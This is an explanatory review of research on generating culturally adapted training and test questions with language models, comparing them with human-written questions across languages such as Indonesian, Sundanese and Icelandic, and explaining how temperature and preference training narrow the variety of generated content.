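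The rewritten prompts often contain very little cultural content. Gemma's instructions were to leave neutral material alone and not to invent new local references. One user asked about the difference between Thai ginger and regular ginger, and the culturally adapted German version changed "regular ginger" to the ginger usually found in shops in this country. Another user asked whether someone can hold a permanent job and a part-time job at once in the UK, and the adapted Spanish version was still about the UK.

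A gain on cultural questions can thus come from training that has nothing to do with the culture. A student has to read the question, understand the language, recall relevant facts and choose an option, and practice at any of these helps as much with a question about weddings as with one about volcanoes. If the student started out worse at cultural questions, it also had more room to improve on them. The answers to the harder prompts were more than twice as long as those to the translated prompts, which gave the student much more text in each language to learn from. The answers to the adapted prompts were slightly shorter than those to the translated prompts, so length doesn't explain the effect of adaptation, and the experiment can't identify the cause.

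In a small comparison, people judged replies to 80 creative writing prompts in German and Spanish. When they preferred the student trained on the mix of adapted and harder prompts, they most often faulted the other model's grammar and fluency. This is weak evidence that the student learned anything about Greece, but a developer who wants a better Greek chatbot can still welcome the improvement, and one rewriting pass takes little compute.

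### Training on questions about culture

Three projects from 2025 trained models on material explicitly about culture. This material contained more cultural content than the rewritten prompts, and training on it produced larger gains on some tests.

In *CultureInstruct*, Pham, Li and colleagues (2025) started from about 2.5 billion web documents. They used keywords for 11 topics to cut these to 12 million, then used a program to select the 214,000 that most resembled existing cultural datasets. Bonito, a specialised model, turned these into questions and other tasks. It made up details when it worked on cultural documents, so the team first trained it on 15,400 examples from GPT-4o. After removing near-duplicates and anything too close to a test question, they had about 430,000 instructions in English, covering 183 countries. Only about 4% concerned social life, because that is difficult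 to find in a general web crawl. They filled the gap with CultureBank, a collection drawn from Reddit and TikTok, and added three other public datasets.

In *CulFiT*, Feng, Gao and colleagues (2025) also wrote questions from collections of cultural statements, but they had the student attempt each question before training. A stronger model wrote a reference answer, split both answers into single facts and compared them. It then wrote a critique listing what the student had missed or got wrong. In training, the student's input was the question, its own first answer and the critique, and its target was the reference answer. This stage used 25,344 examples in English and 20,140 translated into other languages. A second stage used 16,334 pairs of better and worse answers to make the student more likely to give the better ones.

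*CultranAI at PalmX 2025* (Bhatti, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) describes an entry to a competition that used multiple-choice questions in Modern Standard Arabic about Arab culture. The organisers supplied 2,000 training questions. The team added 950 that native speakers had written for another dataset, Palm, and 22,000 from a pipeline that searched the web for questions and answers about particular countries. GPT-4.1 filtered and shortened the pipeline's questions and answers, and wrote the wrong options. In a manual check, 50 of these questions averaged about 7.4 out of 10 for accuracy and clarity.

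| Project | Student | Test | Before (%) | After (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pham and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B | CulturalTeaming questions | 48.8 | 59.5 |
| Pham and colleagues | Qwen2 72B | CulturalTeaming questions | 65.1 | 74.0 |
| Feng and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B | CulturalBench | 66.5 | 73.1 |
| Feng and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B | BLEnD, average of 16 regions | 44.6 | 48.0 |
| Bhatti and colleagues | Fanar, an Arabic-focused model | Competition's development set | 76.6 | 80.6 |

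For the Arabic project, "before" means after training on the organisers' 2,000 questions alone. Without any training Fanar scored 72.4%.

Two of these projects use the name CulturalBench for different tests, which is why the same Llama model's starting scores differ by 18 points. Pham and colleagues cite the CulturalTeaming workshops as their source, and their scores are consistent with the 252 questions written there (48.8% is 123 of 252). Feng and colleagues used 1,224 questions from the later, larger benchmark. On 252 questions, the rise from 48.8% to 59.5% that Pham and colleagues report is 27 more correct answers, which is too many to attribute to chance, although the exact size of the gain is uncertain.

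Both teams also tested on CANDLE, a collection of cultural statements that supplied part of their training data. CultureInstruct's student models improved on it by 0.2 to 10.2 points. The results on CulturalTeaming and BLEnD are more informative, since neither team trained on those tests.

It is also unclear how much of each gain came from the questions. Of the three, only CulFiT tested the parts of its method separately in any detail. On the team's own test of open-ended questions, built much like the training data, the Llama model scored 64.5 out of 100 before fine-tuning and 72.9 after the full method. When the team trained it on only the questions and reference answers, without the student's first answers and the critiques, it scored 68.6. So questions and answers account for about half of the gain, and the critiques for the rest. The critiques probably help because they focus training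 on what this particular student got wrong.

If training had mainly taught missing facts, the student should have gained most on the places it knew least about. On BLEnD, Llama's score after CulFiT rose by 7.7 points for West Java, where it had been very low, and by 4.1 for Ethiopia. But it rose by 6.8 for Britain, where it started at 76%, and by only 0.6 for Nigeria, where it started at 20%. For South Korea it fell by 1.8. The British gain looks like better access to facts Llama already had, or better-formed answers, because Llama probably wasn't short of facts about British daily life. The gain for West Java may include some new knowledge, but the trained model scored only about 20% there and 12% for Ethiopia.

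CultureInstruct's results on etiquette are more encouraging. Llama 3.1 8B improved by 13 points on questions about the Middle East and Africa and by 10 on Latin America. It lost 2 points on America and Europe, where it was already strong, and two of the three other models tested also lost a little there. This pattern roughly fits students learning about less familiar places and forgetting a little about familiar ones, but it would also appear if they had only become less inclined to judge everything by Western manners. Scores on TruthfulQA did not fall significantly, but that test covers common misconceptions, not whether a model retains facts it knew before.

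Some of CultureInstruct's tasks can't have taught much recall. In one, the student writes a title for a text given in the question. When the facts are in the question, the student can get a low loss by copying or summarising them. Pham and colleagues used rank 256 for the smaller models and 128 for the larger ones, and they think the lower rank is why the larger models generally improved less. The larger models also started with more knowledge, which could have the same effect.

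The Arabic team's four-point gain amounts to 20 more correct answers on a development set of 500 questions. The team had also used that set to choose the model and tune the training settings, so the result is somewhat inflated. The final model scored 70.5% on the organisers' 2,000 unseen questions and came fifth. There is no score for the untrained model on those questions, so the gain there could be larger or smaller. In the added questions, the wrong options were often shorter than the right one. A model that learns to pick the longest option will score higher on any test with the same pattern, without knowing more.

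The main comparisons in all three projects are between a trained student and one with less training or none. The harder prompts in *The Art of Asking* show why this is not enough to attribute a gain to the questions' cultural content. A student trained on 430,000 well-made questions about gardening and tax returns might also have done better on CulturalTeaming. The gain would probably be smaller, but only an experiment could show by how much.

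### Human-written questions as training data

The easiest way to test whether it matters who writes the questions is to have the same model answer all of them. Ma, Mizuki and colleagues (2025) did this with general chat data in *Building Instruction-Tuning Datasets from Human-Written Instructions with Open-Weight Large Language Models*. They collected 453,889 opening messages that people had typed to chatbots and had Llama 3.1 405B and Gemma 2 27B write new answers. They compared the result with Magpie, a family of datasets made by giving a chat model the formatting that normally comes before a user's message and having it write the message itself.

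The closest comparisons used Llama 3.1 8B as the student, and GPT-4 scored its replies in 80 test conversations from 1 to 10. After training on 49,052 question-answer pairs with answers from Llama 3.1 405B, the student scored 6.20 with human-written questions and 5.61 with generated ones. With 200,000 pairs and answers from Gemma, it scored 6.50 and 5.82, respectively.

This is good evidence that questions from real people make better training data, at least for general chat, but filtering complicates the comparison. To match the sizes of the datasets, the team had a model rate the answers to the human-written questions and kept the best 49,052 pairs out of more than 450,000. Magpie's makers filter their data in a similar way, but a larger pool offers more pairs to choose from. For one of the four student models, a 13-billion-parameter OLMo, a Magpie dataset gave the best overall result,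 perhaps because it included longer conversations and the human-written set did not.

The same project then translated the English questions into Japanese with DeepL and had the two teachers answer in Japanese. Students trained on these pairs became much better at following Japanese instructions, and four out of five beat the official chat versions of the same models. They improved at writing, role-play and science but remained weak in the humanities category, which includes Japanese history and social manners. A model did clearly better in that category if it had been trained on a large amount of ordinary Japanese text before any fine-tuning, a step called continued pre-training.

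This fits the distinction between gaining access to existing knowledge and learning new facts. The model had already learned general science from English text, and fine-tuning let it use that knowledge in Japanese. Much of what it needed to know about Japanese manners was missing. Human-written questions did not fill this gap, because the people who wrote them were using English and mostly had no reason to ask about Japan.

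The choice of teacher also mattered. In Japanese, Gemma 2 27B scored only 0.32 points above the much larger Llama 3.1 405B. Yet Llama 3.1 8B scored 5.64 after training on Gemma's answers and 5.05 after training on the larger Llama's, and the other four students also scored higher with Gemma's answers. A developer can't choose a teacher for a new language based only on its performance in English.

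An older comparison by Das, de Langis and colleagues (2024), *Under the Surface*, had less clear-cut results. They fine-tuned Llama 2 on 10,000 examples from each of four datasets and repeated this three times with different random samples. Two were machine-written (Self-Instruct and a cleaned version of Alpaca) and two came from people (Dolly and Supernatural Instructions). They measured how close the model's answers were to reference answers on two other collections of human-written tasks.

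| Training set | Source | Similarity on FLAN 2021 | Similarity on Instructions in the Wild |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dolly | People | 0.339 | 0.424 |
| Cleaned Alpaca | Model | 0.304 | 0.638 |
| Supernatural Instructions | People | 0.229 | 0.281 |
| Self-Instruct | Model | 0.132 | 0.244 |

Das and colleagues conclude that both human-written datasets did better than both generated ones at equal size, but their figures don't support that. On FLAN, a collection built from academic language tasks, the human-written Dolly came first, but Supernatural Instructions, also human-written, came behind the generated Alpaca. On Instructions in the Wild, Alpaca did best by a wide margin. Scores differed about as much within each kind of data as between the two kinds. The human-written and generated sets also had different answers, so even a clear win for the human-written sets would not have shown that the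 questions were responsible.

Their work on errors is more useful for cultural data. They checked 800 examples from four generated datasets by hand and found more errors in questions with one specific answer, which include most questions of cultural knowledge, than in open or creative tasks. They also deliberately corrupted half of the answers in Supernatural Instructions, and the student trained on them did worse. A local person who only corrects wrong answers could therefore improve a training set, even if a model had written every question in it.

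None of these comparisons is about cultural questions. No published study appears to train the same student on equal numbers of human-written and generated questions about one culture, with the same source of answers for both. *Synthetic Data Generation for Culturally Nuanced Commonsense Reasoning in Low-Resource Languages* (Pranida, Genadi and Koto, 2025) comes closest. It covers Javanese and Sundanese, two Indonesian languages with more than 110 million speakers between them. Each item is a four-sentence story with a right and a wrong ending, and the student has to tell the endings apart or write the ending itself.

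Six models wrote training stories on topics such as weddings, farming and traditional games, working from examples that the researchers translated and adapted by hand. A filter cut the 12,000 stories to 1,220. The filter's decisions matched human ratings only about 68% of the time, so it probably let some bad stories through and threw out some good ones. For comparison, the researchers machine-translated 1,000 existing Indonesian stories into each language. They then tested the student models on 1,124 stories that native speakers wrote from scratch. The generated stories were better training data than the translated ones.

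The study had no human-written training set, so it can't show whether people would have done better still, but it does show that the generated stories were a serious alternative. Two native speakers rated samples in each language, and both found 96% of GPT-4o's Sundanese stories culturally relevant, the same as for the human-written ones. In Javanese the figures were 68% and 66%. But only 80% of GPT-4o's Sundanese stories were correct, compared with all of the human-written ones. The models also had a list of cultural topics and locally adapted examples to work from, which the machine translator did not, so the people who prepared them deserve some of the credit for beating translation.

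## How generated cultural questions differ from human-written ones

Native speakers found GPT-4o's Sundanese stories culturally relevant as often as the stories people wrote, but a yes-or-no judgement can miss large differences in content. *Can LLM Generate Culturally Relevant Commonsense QA Data?* (Putri, Haznitrama and colleagues, 2024) makes the closest direct comparison of questions. People and GPT-4 Turbo wrote questions about the same concepts in Indonesian, the national language, and in Sundanese, which has much less text for models to learn from. The model's questions were generated between October and December 2023, so the error rates below come from a three-year-old model.

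### Three sets of questions about Indonesia

One person listed 150 concepts in each of five categories: food, places, culture, history and activities. The concepts were general, such as "duck" or "lime leaves", and names of particular dishes were not allowed.

Twelve native speakers, six for each language, then wrote multiple-choice questions with five options. They came from Java and Bali, and each had lived for at least 15 years in a region where people speak the language. They worked from their own knowledge and avoided web searches and language models as far as possible. Two people wrote questions for each concept, which produced about 1,500 questions per language. Reviewers sent faulty questions back for correction, and then five other annotators answered each question. The team dropped a few questions that most of these annotators found ambiguous. The human-written set cost a little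 over $3,000, or about a dollar a question.

GPT-4 Turbo received the same concepts, up to five at a time, and wrote a question, five options and an answer for each. After removing duplicates and questions that didn't mention their concept, the team had 1,063 generated questions in Indonesian and 1,183 in Sundanese.

The adapted questions came from CommonsenseQA, a set of English questions about everyday life. The team picked out about 2,000 that contained names, places or concepts, such as snow, that don't suit Indonesia. GPT-4 Turbo rewrote them in Indonesian, and Google Translate turned the Indonesian versions into Sundanese. Filtering left 1,855 questions in each language.

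### Errors

To measure quality, the researchers reviewed 158 adapted questions and 300 generated ones in each language. They counted even the smallest slip as an error.

| Part checked | Language | Adapted: free of errors (%) | Generated: free of errors (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question | Indonesian | 75 | 69 |
| Question | Sundanese | 15 | 51 |
| Answer options | Indonesian | 63 | 93 |
| Answer options | Sundanese | 39 | 59 |

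In Indonesian, the two methods produced questions of similar quality. The six-point gap between them could be due to chance with samples of this size, and more than half of the faulty generated questions had only typos or similar slips.

In Sundanese, generating the questions directly worked far better than adapting them. The adapted questions had been converted from English to Indonesian and then to Sundanese, and Google Translate was weak at the second step. For example, it translated the Indonesian word for a house gecko as "house lizard". Translation errors spoiled 41% of the adapted Sundanese questions and clumsy sentences spoiled another 23%, even though all the questions had passed a back-translation check.

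The team had also tried using GPT-4 Turbo to adapt English questions directly into Sundanese, but 90% of a trial batch contained errors. About half of the errors were inventions, such as *garuda puspa* (literally "eagle flower") for "bald eagle", which doesn't exist. When the model generated questions from the Indonesian list, it had no foreign concepts to replace, but its Sundanese was imperfect and it had no translator to rely on.

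The generated Sundanese often slipped into Indonesian, and nearly a third of the Sundanese questions had answer options in the wrong language. Many Sundanese speakers also know Indonesian and could still answer these questions, but the questions would train a student model to mix the two languages. Another 8% had invalid options, usually because none of the five was correct.

The human-written questions have no comparable error rate because reviewers had already corrected them. Their first drafts also had faults. One annotator asked about the most famous type of restaurant in the world, which has nothing to do with Indonesia. Another asked which cake people usually serve at Eid, but all five options were correct. Part of the quality difference between the finished sets is therefore due to the review, and generated questions would also have benefited from one.

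### Correct but general

A question can be free of errors and still have little to do with Indonesia. For the concept *kerupuk*, the crackers that Indonesians eat with many meals, GPT-4 Turbo wrote a question about what crackers are usually made of (tapioca flour). A person wrote one about what *kerupuk rambak* are made of (animal skin). A student model that had learned only the general fact would get the question about rambak wrong.

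Putri and colleagues print one pair of generated and human-written questions for each category. For "harvest", GPT-4 Turbo wrote a question about what people do when the harvest season arrives, with "picking agricultural produce" as the answer. The human-written question was about what villagers do after a good harvest, and the answer was to hold a *syukuran*, a gathering to give thanks. For "mountain", the generated question was about where mountains usually are (in highlands), and for "era" it was about the period after the Cold War. These three generated questions would suit almost any country. The team chose the pairs as illustrations, so the pairs can't show how common the problem was.

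Some of the human-written questions in these pairs are shallow too. One asks for the highest mountain in Indonesia and another asks how long the New Order, President Suharto's rule, lasted. The answers to both are in any encyclopedia. For "dance", the model and the person both asked which dance comes from Bali. The model's answer was Kecak, but its other options included Pendet, which is also Balinese and was the correct answer to the person's question. The person's question had a similar flaw, because it treated the *topeng*, or mask dance, as a wrong answer even though Bali has mask dances too.

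The adapted questions had a different weakness. When GPT-4 Turbo replaced foreign concepts with Indonesian ones, it repeatedly chose "komodo", the giant lizard found on a few islands in the east of the country. A question about a beaver became one about a komodo. Error checks don't catch this, because a komodo is a valid Indonesian concept. By that standard, 96% of the adapted concepts in the Indonesian sample were acceptable. The model also made few large changes, and in about three-quarters of the sample it only translated the concept, as when "tower" became *menara*.

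### Fewer different words

Vocabulary is a rough measure of how varied a set of questions is. About 65% of the distinct words in the generated set also occur in the human-written set, but only 40% of those in the human-written set occur in the generated one. Words that only people used include *kalis*, for dough that is fully kneaded, and *cimol*, a street snack made from tapioca flour.

The human-written set has 8,596 different words, about 1.3 times as many as the generated set's 6,677. Much of this gap may be due to size, since the human-written set also has 1.3 to 1.4 times as many questions, depending on the language. But vocabulary normally grows more slowly than the amount of text, so size may not account for the whole gap. The overlap percentages are only a rough guide, because with these word totals they imply two different numbers of shared words.

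In the Javanese and Sundanese stories from Pranida and colleagues, people used more different words than GPT-4o even though they wrote fewer stories. They used 4,693 in 594 Sundanese stories, while GPT-4o used 3,444 in 1,000. In Javanese, people used 3,497 in 529 stories and GPT-4o used 3,073 in 1,000. This suggests that native speakers draw on a wider vocabulary.

But a large vocabulary isn't always a good sign. Mixtral, the weakest of the six models in that project, used almost as many different Sundanese words as people did, but 16 of its 100 most frequent words were loanwords.

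Pranida and colleagues also measured variety by comparing words within short stretches of text, and GPT-4o nearly matched people (0.82 against 0.84 in Sundanese). This measure doesn't detect repetition across stories. Models often gave their Javanese characters the same common names, such as Ayu, Eko and Sari, but a name that appears once in each of a hundred stories hardly affects the score.

### Easier for models to answer

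Putri and colleagues tested 12 models, which generally scored higher on the generated questions than on the human-written ones. The gap tended to narrow as the models got better, especially among OpenAI's models. Aya, a multilingual model trained largely on translated data, did well overall for an open model, but its score dropped sharply on the human-written questions.

Some models did much better on the generated questions, most likely because general questions are easier. Errors in the generated questions don't explain much of the difference, because scores changed little when the researchers corrected a sample of 300. GPT-4 Turbo may also have had an advantage because it wrote both the questions and the answers, so its own score partly measured whether it agreed with its earlier answers. MistralOrca, one of the models that did much better, had been trained on answers from GPT-4, so it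 may have had a similar advantage.

Generated questions can be easier even when culture plays no part. In *What Has Been Lost with Synthetic Evaluation?*, Gill, Ravichander and Marasović (2025) used GPT-4 Turbo to recreate two English reading-comprehension tests, one about negation and one about quantities. After several rounds of prompt revision, 73% of the generated negation questions and 89% of the quantity questions followed the original guidelines. The tests also included small edits to the passages or questions that changed the right answer. NLP researchers generally preferred the generated edits to the human-written ones, but the generated edits were easier for models, and models ranked differently on the two versions. Some of the gap in the Indonesian study may therefore arise because models tend to write simple questions, rather than because they lack cultural knowledge.

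The answer options also made the Indonesian test easier. GPT-4 Turbo got about 90% on the human-written Indonesian questions when it could choose from five options. It got 75% on a random sample of 100 with the options removed. Most of its wrong answers were too general. One question was about the song that people must sing during the moment of silence at a flag ceremony. GPT-4 Turbo picked the right title from the options, but without them it replied that people don't usually sing then.

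Other answers are less clearly wrong. Asked which dishes people eat with chopsticks, the model listed Japanese, Korean and Chinese food. The researchers marked this wrong because Indonesians eat many local noodle dishes with chopsticks, but the question didn't mention Indonesia. Asked where there are many villas, the model began with Bali and went on to Tuscany and Provence, which the researchers also marked wrong. The people who wrote these questions did so for other Indonesians and had no reason to name the country. The 15-point drop therefore reflects both gaps in knowledge and failures to guess which country a question was about.

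Putri and colleagues strongly advise anyone who tests a model on the generated questions to also report its score on the human-written ones, because a high score on the generated set alone doesn't show that a model is robust. This is sensible, and it takes almost no extra work once both sets exist.

The study tested models on these questions but did not train any on them, so it can't show that a student model would learn more from a question about rambak than from one about tapioca flour. Many of the open models did poorly even on the generated questions, which suggests that a small student model could still learn something from questions that are easy for GPT-4.

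### Errors in later models

Nobody appears to have repeated the Indonesian comparison with a model from 2026. Later studies that cover parts of it suggest that surface errors have become less common, at least in languages with a fair amount of available text.

The best evidence comes from the Indian dataset UPDESH. Chitale and colleagues had native speakers of five Indian languages rate 2,000 items that Qwen3-235B, an open Chinese model from 2025, had generated from Wikipedia pages in those languages. Only 27 of 10,000 ratings were zero, the lowest score on a three-point scale. Serious failures were therefore rare, but with such a coarse scale and no human-written items for comparison, the ratings don't show that the generated items were as good as human-written ones.

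Models still write in the wrong language when asked for some smaller ones. When the same project's model translated English into Assamese, it often produced Bengali, which has many more speakers and nearly the same script. GPT-4 Turbo made the same kind of mistake in 2023, writing Indonesian instead of Sundanese.

Ingimundarson, Friðriksdóttir and colleagues (2026), in *Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?*, found much worse results for Icelandic. Three of them checked 250 questions that Gemini 1.5 Pro, a model from 2024, had written from Icelandic Wikipedia, and accepted fewer than half. From an article about the philosopher Salvör Nordal, the model wrote a question about which couple had a son called Sigurjón Nordal. The listed answer was Salvör's parents, but the article doesn't mention Sigurjón.

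Another set, which GPT-4o wrote from Icelandic Wikipedia and people then corrected, was much better. Different models wrote the two sets, so the correction may not explain all of the difference.

The Icelandic study also suggests that work credited to people may have been done by machine. The makers of Belebele, a reading test, say they used human translators and no machine translation. But in the Icelandic version, an answer option that should name the country Turkey uses the word for the bird, and Ingimundarson and colleagues suspect that the translators used machine translation. Any comparison between human and generated questions depends on people having done the work themselves, which will be harder to ensure now that nearly everyone has a chatbot.

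### General and repetitive questions in later models

Generality has been a more persistent problem than errors in generated questions. *Global PIQA* (2025) describes a test of everyday knowledge in more than 100 languages, written by over 350 researchers in 146 groups. Most groups wrote their questions entirely by hand, but 16 used a language model for first drafts, then filtered and edited them. Two of these groups reported keeping 14.6% and 22.0% of their drafts, respectively. A Tamil group tried several leading models and found the results "consistently inadequate".

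One of the groups worked in Indonesian with GPT-5, which is almost two years newer than the GPT-4 Turbo model Putri and colleagues used. The group still found the drafts "often fairly generic", and a native speaker rewrote at least 50 of the 204 examples to include local foods, household habits and traditional objects. The group didn't count the generic drafts, so we can't tell how much GPT-5 improved on GPT-4 Turbo.

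A Japanese group used ChatGPT both to generate new examples and to adapt existing ones. Native speakers accepted 66 of 300 generated examples (22%) and 35 of 145 adapted ones (24%). Direct generation had no advantage here or in the wording of Indonesian questions. It probably helps most in languages like Sundanese, where translation is poor.

These rejection rates reflect more than cultural depth. A draft could fail for being too easy or ambiguous, because each example needed one clearly right and one clearly wrong solution that were as similar as possible. People also write plenty of general questions. Although the organisers encouraged local subjects and most groups wrote by hand, only 41% of the 29,100 examples in the full collection counted as culturally specific. Many of those mention a local dish or custom but can be answered without knowing about it. The organisers had to favour culturally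 specific examples to raise their share to 60% in the final test.

Models also still repeat themselves. *MAKIEval* (2025) measures how many different things models name when they write about a topic in a given country. *To Kill a Mockingbird* came up in 499 of 500 texts written from English prompts about books in the United States. Prompting in a country's own language gave slightly more variety on average (26.5 different items instead of 23.6), though there were many exceptions. The models in this test were not writing questions, but a teacher model that repeated itself in this way would write many questions about the same novel.

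### Whose questions they are

Putri and colleagues gave people and the model the same concepts, so their study can't show what each would have chosen to write about. Borah, Jin and Mihalcea (2025), in *The Curious Case of Curiosity across Human Cultures and LLMs*, came closer to testing this. They compared questions that people in 18 countries had posted on Yahoo! Answers with questions from six models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4. They prompted each model to assume it was from a particular country and to write questions on a topic based on that cultural context.

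The published examples of generated questions come from a small model, Llama 3 8B. Under "family and relationships", someone in Argentina asked, "Do I miss someone with whom I didn't have a relationship?" The model's question was about balancing individual freedom with family responsibilities. Under "society and culture", someone in Singapore asked whether the coronavirus or climate change was more dangerous. The model's question was about the impact of globalisation on local traditions. For France, the model's question was about the role of public holidays in society.

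The question about French holidays reads like an essay title for foreign students. French people know what they do on public holidays and are more likely to wonder whether the shops will be open. The prompt partly explains this difference, because it included an instruction to the model to think about its cultural context, which people on Yahoo! Answers didn't have. But developers often give teacher models similar prompts, so training sets may well contain many questions written from an outsider's viewpoint.

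Borah and colleagues then scored the questions for style, including how ambiguous and how open-ended they were. Scores varied more between countries for the human questions (standard deviation 0.0785) than for the models' questions (0.029), so the models made the countries look more alike than they are. The models matched people best in Western countries. GPT-5 was furthest from the human scores and Llama 3 8B was closest, so newer and larger models were not better at matching people. However, the non-English questions had been translated into English with Google Translate, which may have added some differences between countries that weren't in the originals.

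Models were also poor at predicting which topics interest people. For most of them, including GPT-5, topic rankings correlated slightly negatively with the number of questions people posted on Yahoo! Answers. They overestimated interest in family and entertainment and underestimated it in the arts, beauty and business. The site attracted a particular kind of user, so its questions are an imperfect guide to a whole country's interests.

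Training a model on human-written questions can close some of this gap. When the researchers trained Llama 3 8B on questions from Reddit forums for Brazil, Britain and the Philippines, the difference between its questions and human ones shrank by up to half. The model's style improved much more than its choice of topics, so a developer could end up with a teacher model whose questions sound more Brazilian but are still about the wrong topics.

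Models also miss differences in what people find acceptable. *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (2026) compares survey results from 90 societies with estimates from four models. People in Algeria and Saudi Arabia answered the same survey in Arabic, so wording could not explain the difference between their answers. None of the four models reproduced that difference, whether the prompt was in English or Arabic. Prompts in languages other than English sometimes made the models' estimates vary more between societies, but the extra variation fit the survey results better in only two of the four models.

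This study was about ratings rather than questions, but a teacher model needs the same knowledge to write answers about etiquette. If the model can't distinguish Algerian manners from Saudi ones, the training pairs it writes for the two countries will probably contain the same advice.

The table brings together the kinds of difference these studies found.

| Kind of difference | Example | In later models |
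|---|---|---|
| Error | Sundanese questions with answer options in Indonesian | Less common, but persists in some smaller languages |
| Generality | A question about what crackers are made of, where a person wrote about rambak | Persists in GPT-5's Indonesian drafts |
| Repetition | A komodo in place of a beaver and other foreign concepts | Persists, as with *To Kill a Mockingbird* |
| Outsider's viewpoint | A question about the role of public holidays in French society | Uncertain, since the printed examples come from a small 2024 model |
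| Missing variation | No sign of the surveyed difference between Algeria and Saudi Arabia | Persists in the 2026 comparison |

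## Why generated questions drift towards the familiar

A language model writes by drawing one token at a time from a list of candidates, each with its own probability. Developers can adjust these probabilities with a setting called temperature. A low temperature makes the most likely tokens even more likely, which helps keep the text fluent and on topic but also makes rare subjects appear less often.

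### Sampling favours the common

Suppose a teacher model has to write about a region's food and has four dishes to choose from, with shares of 50, 30, 15 and 5%. A temperature of T raises each share p to the power 1/T and then rescales the results so that they add up to 100%:

q_i = p_i^(1/T) / Σ_j p_j^(1/T)

| Dish | Temperature 1 (%) | Temperature 0.6 (%) | Temperature 0.3 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
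| Most common | 50 | 63 | 83 |
| Second | 30 | 27 | 15 |
| Third | 15 | 8.5 | 1.5 |
| Rarest | 5 | 1.4 | 0.04 |

At a temperature of 0.3, a set of 1,000 questions contains the rarest dish 0.4 times on average, instead of 50. About two in three such sets leave it out.

Real models apply temperature token by token, so the most common answer can lose share. Suppose rendang has a share of 40% and three dishes whose names begin with "nasi" have 20% each. At the first word, "nasi" leads by 60 to 40, and a temperature of 0.3 widens this to about 79 to 21. Each nasi dish then has about 26%, and rendang drops from the most common dish to the least common. But the familiar name usually gains, as when GPT-4 Turbo kept replacing foreign concepts with komodos.

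Yin, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Large Language Models via Fully Self-Synthetic Data*, had a small Google model write 10,000 prompts on any subject at a temperature of 0.6. The repetition rate was 45.7%. Four of the five most frequent prompts asked for a summary of *Pride and Prejudice*, and these four appeared 744 times in total. They differ only in a phrase or in the asterisks around the title, so a count of exact copies would miss some of the repetition. When the researchers gave the model a different persona for each prompt, such as a political analyst who specialises in El Salvador, the rate fell to 0.7%, which suggests that the model could write varied prompts but needed the personas to supply the variety.

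A developer could also set the temperature to 1, which leaves the model's own shares unchanged, but in practice this often makes little difference. *Validating LLM-Generated Synthetic Survey Samples* (2026) reports that survey answers from GPT, Gemini and Grok had nearly the same spread at temperatures of 0.2, 0.5 and 1.0. *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?* (2026) tested the same range on versions of OLMo, an open model. Only the version whose training had stopped at supervised fine-tuning became much more varied; its self-similarity score fell from 99.2 to 76.9.

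Training questions need varied subjects more than varied wording. *Dynamic Context Evolution for Scalable Synthetic Data Generation* (2026) describes batches of generated exam questions and other data. By the fiftieth batch, the same structures had come back with superficial changes. The paper argues that temperature varies the words but not the underlying concepts. The researchers couldn't adjust the temperature of GPT-5-mini when they used it.

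If temperature makes so little difference, the shares must already be very uneven at a temperature of 1. A likely reason is preference training, in which a model learns from people's choices between two answers. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) cites work that traced the loss of variety to this stage. In one test after this training, for between 40 and 79% of the questions, all the answers to the same question meant the same thing.

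*Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) gives a mechanism for this drift. Annotators tend to prefer the answer that a base model (one pretrained but not fine-tuned) finds more likely, even when both are equally correct. Suppose this preference adds α log p to the reward for an answer with probability p. Standard preference training maximises the reward minus a penalty of weight β for drifting from the original model. Among equally good answers, the best distribution is then proportional to p^(1 + α/β).

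This is the same formula as for temperature. If α equals β, the four dishes have shares of about 68%, 25%, 6% and 0.7%, as they would at a temperature of 0.5, and sampling at a temperature of 1 then gives these shares instead of the original ones. Collecting more preferences doesn't help, because the annotators' taste is the same in a larger sample. In this simple case, a temperature of 2 would restore the original shares, but a real model at that setting would also be more likely to choose a nonsensical token at each step.

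The narrowing isn't inevitable. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse* also found models whose outputs were too varied, and supervised fine-tuning could bring a model closer to the right amount of variety whether it started with too much or too little. But that requires a dataset with the right variety, which developers who need a teacher model usually lack.

The loss can be hard to see in an average. In the maths problems that Suchdev and Lovato had models adapt for other countries, the variety of names, foods and places fell by only about 0.2 bits on average. By comparison, the variety of the four dishes falls from 1.6 bits to 0.7 when the temperature drops from 1 to 0.3. But many of Suchdev and Lovato's categories were too small to show a loss. Among those with more than 20 items, only 6% showed no change.

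### What the teacher doesn't know

A fifth dish that is absent from the teacher's training data has a share of zero, which changing the temperature can't raise. Much everyday practice is also absent. Shen, Logeswaran and colleagues (2024) note in *Understanding the Capabilities and Limitations of Large Language Models for Cultural Commonsense* that common sense is "often unspoken and unwritten", because people assume that others share it. Someone who grew up with a custom has little reason to explain it online.

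Researchers asked models the same simple questions about five countries, such as the usual colour of a wedding dress or which side of a car the driver sits on. GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, answered 81% correctly for the United States, 85% for China and 81% for India, but only 53% for Kenya and 44% for Iran. Guessing would have scored about 25%. Asking in Farsi raised the score for Iran to 51%, while asking in Swahili lowered the score for Kenya to 45%. The results for China and India suggest that the amount of available text matters more than whether a country is Western.

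Models have improved a great deal since then, so current tests need harder questions. For *MSQA*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026) had native speakers write 1,064 short-answer questions from local sources in 11 languages, including Thai, Malay and Korean. Each question has a single answer that can't change over time. Of the 21 models they tested, 17 answered fewer than half the questions correctly. Gemini 3.1 Pro did best with 67.9%, followed by GPT-5.5 with 55.1%. The researchers found direct evidence in English for only 43 of the 913 questions in other languages.

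These scores understate how well the models would do in ordinary use. The writers tested questions on commercial models, and reviewers revised or replaced some that were easy for three models. GPT-5.5 scored 58.8 on the English questions, below its scores for French, Russian, Korean and Portuguese, so selecting for difficulty must explain some of the low scores. Gemini 3.1 Pro also graded the answers, including its own.

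The models' overconfidence is a bigger problem when using one as a teacher. Most models were right only 20 to 50% of the time when they reported more than 90% confidence. A developer who tells a teacher model to skip subjects where it reports low confidence will therefore still keep many wrong answers.

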